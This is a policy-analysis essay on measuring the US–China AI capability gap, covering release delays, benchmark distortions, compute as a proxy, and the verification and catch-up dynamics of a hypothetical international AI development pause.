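Dotterrer thinks the skill of fitting a general model to a military job spreads much more slowly than algorithms do, because people learn it inside a particular organisation. The US Army trains officers to do this work, but those in its AI Scholars programme have worse promotion outcomes than the army as a whole, so some may leave. Spending money to keep them might bring a more lasting advantage than spending it on a better model.

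### Showing and hiding

A state that reveals a secret weapon can frighten its rivals, but it gives up surprise and lets them prepare a defence. If it conceals the weapon, they will be "unaware of, and unimpressed by" its real strength, as *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) puts it. The paper finds that states are more willing to reveal a capability when it might be duplicated and when rivals may be unable to counter it.

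A frontier model fits both conditions fairly well, because other companies soon match it and there is no simple defence against it. A particular software flaw fits the second condition badly, because victims can repair the flaw as soon as they learn of it. Governments should therefore be more willing to boast about their models than about the flaws those models have found.

A capability can be revealed in part. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. Anthropic did something similar when it described what Mythos could do but gave the model only to selected partners. AI companies also need to sell their models, which gives them a reason to reveal them that navies don't have.

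The weapons a rival chooses to show can be misleading even when they are real. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck and looked formidable. American ships were better but looked feeble because they kept their missiles inside the hull. A model that does brilliantly on a well-known test may similarly look stronger than it is.

States sometimes reveal a capability to push a rival into wasting resources. War on the Rocks gives the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as examples of the United States using this approach successfully against the Soviet Union. The same tactic would be riskier with AI, because a country that builds too many data centres in response to an exaggerated American lead can still use them to catch up.

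### Why the visible gap can be wrong

Outsiders usually date a model by its release, but its developer may have had it for months. If American and Chinese companies both wait the same time before release, the visible gap is correct. Otherwise

true gap = visible gap + American delay − Chinese delay.

ChinaTalk's estimate of a gap of about nine months assumes that American companies wait two months to release their models and Chinese companies don't wait at all. If Chinese companies also wait two months, the true gap is seven months, and if they wait four, it is five. Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief that China has models it hasn't made public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

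Tests can also misstate the gap between the leader and a follower. Two models that both answer 98% of the questions correctly look equal, even if one could solve much harder problems. A follower's model can also look better than it is if its training data included the test questions. Both errors make the gap look too narrow. The gap will look too wide if the testers use tools and settings that suit the leader's model and don't adjust them for the follower's.

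Even a small scoring error matters when an analyst converts scores into months. If the best models gain one point a month on an index, a two-point error changes the estimated gap by two months, almost a third of the current American lead. The choice of test can matter more, since Kimi K3 nearly caught up at coding but remained far behind at cyberattacks. Officials can therefore quote the coding result to argue for funding a crash programme, or the cyberattack result to argue against it.

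### Chips, power and buildings

Governments can see and control compute more easily than any other part of AI. They can license chip sales, inspect data centres and pay for power lines, but they can't do any of these things to an idea. Export controls and the Pentagon's plan for an AI Arsenal both concentrate on hardware, probably partly for this reason and partly because hardware matters.

Even the visible parts of AI don't clearly show which country is ahead. Dotterrer reports that the United States has more than 4,000 data centres and China about 400, and that the biggest American companies outspend their Chinese counterparts five to one. But China can generate more than twice as much electricity and is adding capacity much faster. Counting data centres also ignores their size, and counting chips inside China misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

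A better test of compute as a proxy is whether it predicts the gap between models. Suppose a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and both use the same share of their compute for training. Algorithms get about three times as efficient every year, so the Chinese company could match today's best American model in about 14 months without buying more chips. If its compute also doubled every six months, the growth rate Gan assumes, it could match that model in about six months.

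Six months is close to the observed gap, so compute passes this test. But the national ratio of nine to one gives 10 or 11 months, and the ratio of 3.5 to 1 gives only four months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest outside estimate. Compute is therefore a useful proxy if an analyst compares the right companies and knows how fast algorithms are improving, but outsiders mostly don't know that rate.

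A rival can't train a very large model without a lot of chips, so evidence that it lacks them is good evidence against a large secret programme. Having plenty of chips is much weaker evidence that such a programme exists, because the rival may be using them for something else, such as running a shopping website.

A country's share of the world's compute is a poor guide to what its military can do in battle. Even a country with most of that compute could have very little available where it is fighting, because ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose their connection to distant data centres. They therefore need models that run on local hardware.

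### How long a paused leader has to react

Chips also matter for arms control, because inspectors can count them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited ones.

If the leader pauses and the follower cheats, the leader stays ahead only if

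detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time,

unless the pause was about to end anyway.

Suppose the leader pauses with a six-month lead, and the follower secretly makes two months of progress every month. The follower catches up in three months. If inspectors take two months to notice and the leader needs another month and a half to restart, the leader restarts a month behind. If inspectors notice after one month, the leader restarts with a month of its lead left. But if better AI or extra chips let the follower make three months of progress every month, it catches up in two months, and the leader restarts behind even if inspectors notice after one month.

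A follower that depends on copying takes longer to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Let *u* be how much copying adds to the follower's speed when the leader pauses, divided by how much its own research adds. If the follower was keeping pace until then, and its own research stays at the same speed, Gan shows that

catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

A six-month lead lasts about 12 months if four-fifths of the follower's speed comes from copying (*u* = 4), about eight months if half does, and six months if the follower copies nothing.

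A follower that starts cheating later in the pause also catches up faster, because both sides keep adding chips. The visible gap stays the same during the pause because neither side's models improve. The table gives Gan's catch-up times, in months, for a follower that begins six months behind.

| Follower | Cheats at the start | Cheats after 1 year | Cheats after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its speed from copying | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
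| Gets 41% of its speed from copying | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

In the first row, an inspection system that needs ten months to find a secret project would work at the start of the pause, provided the leader could restart within two months. A year into the pause, the same system would find the project only after the follower had overtaken the leader.

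The first row is Gan's main example, but it probably underestimates how fast Chinese research is. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement and worked backwards to find how much the follower copies, which gave a follower whose own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. Parrack estimates that American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, which implies about 53% for a leading Chinese company. The second row uses 42%, so the real catch-up time could be even shorter than that row shows.

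### What it takes to deter cheating

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, it ends up in the race. With a 32% chance of that, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, so the country gains nothing over keeping the agreement. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

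When the catch-up time halves, inspectors must work twice as hard to have the same chance of finding a cheat in time. At the cost Gan assumes, neither country will pay for enough inspection once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. That happens after about 19 months in the main example and after two and a half months with the follower in the second row. With the follower in the third row, the agreement fails from the start.

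Some terms would make the agreement in the main example last longer. It lasts almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much, or about 25 months if both countries instead commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it. If compute doubles every three months rather than every six, the agreement lasts only 11 months.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race that nobody wanted. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader but still loses the longer race, even if the leader waits out a full three-year pause. Cheating is worthwhile there only if a country can do something valuable with a temporary lead.

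Public releases would be a poor way to detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company eventually deploys its model for profit. If the rival is developing at half speed and the deployment lag is four months, a company that races in secret is two months ahead when the rival finds out. An army might never release its model. Inspectors would have to look for the chips or get inside the companies.

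### Alarm or restraint?

Uncertainty about software can make a government expect the worst. Satellites helped settle the missile gap debate, but no photograph can show that China doesn't have a better model on a private server. The unreleased models Perez warns about could make the gap smaller or larger than it looks, but a cautious official will plan for the case in which China is stronger. Gan adds that during a pause the "visible gap is a poor measure of the time to respond", so an official could be right to worry even when the models haven't changed.

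The same uncertainty can also be an argument against a crash programme. If rivals copy new methods within months, a huge effort to build one outstanding model gives only a very short advantage. Dotterrer wants the United States to win the competition but thinks it "cannot treat AI advantage as a stockpile". He would concentrate on getting new models into use quickly, which the Pentagon has told its offices to do within 30 days of a public release.

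This second argument overlooks the rival's own delay in adopting AI. If both armies take two years to adopt a new model, an American lead of seven months in the laboratory becomes a seven-month lead in the field two years later. The rival's army would have to adopt AI faster for a brief lead to disappear before it is useful. Crash programmes also pay for chips and power lines, which last longer than any one model.

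The evidence that leads are short is still stronger than the evidence that China has a hidden lead. Followers have repeatedly matched published models, and China's shortage of chips makes a large secret programme unlikely. Steady spending on newer models, trained people and faster adoption therefore looks wiser than a single surge. Money for inspectors and intelligence would also help by narrowing the range of rivals a government has to prepare for. A surge makes more sense if a lead of a few months would let a country do something its rival could never undo.

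### Testing the warning time

Researchers could measure much of this without China's help. A company could hide a training run among the ordinary work in its own data centres and see how long outside auditors took to find it. The companies that paused training in 2026 could publish how long they took to return to full speed. RAND or someone else could repeat the study of software flaws with flaws discovered after 2025.

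If embedded evaluators recorded when American models reached each level of capability, intelligence analysts could test their accuracy by estimating the same dates from public information alone, as they have to do for Chinese companies. If their estimates were usually wrong by three months, an apparent one-month change in the gap with China would not justify changing a budget.

The drills would measure how long detection and restarting take, and the safety of a pause depends on both. If auditors needed two months to find the hidden run and the company needed another month to restart, a six-month lead would be safe only if the follower made less than six months of progress in those three months.
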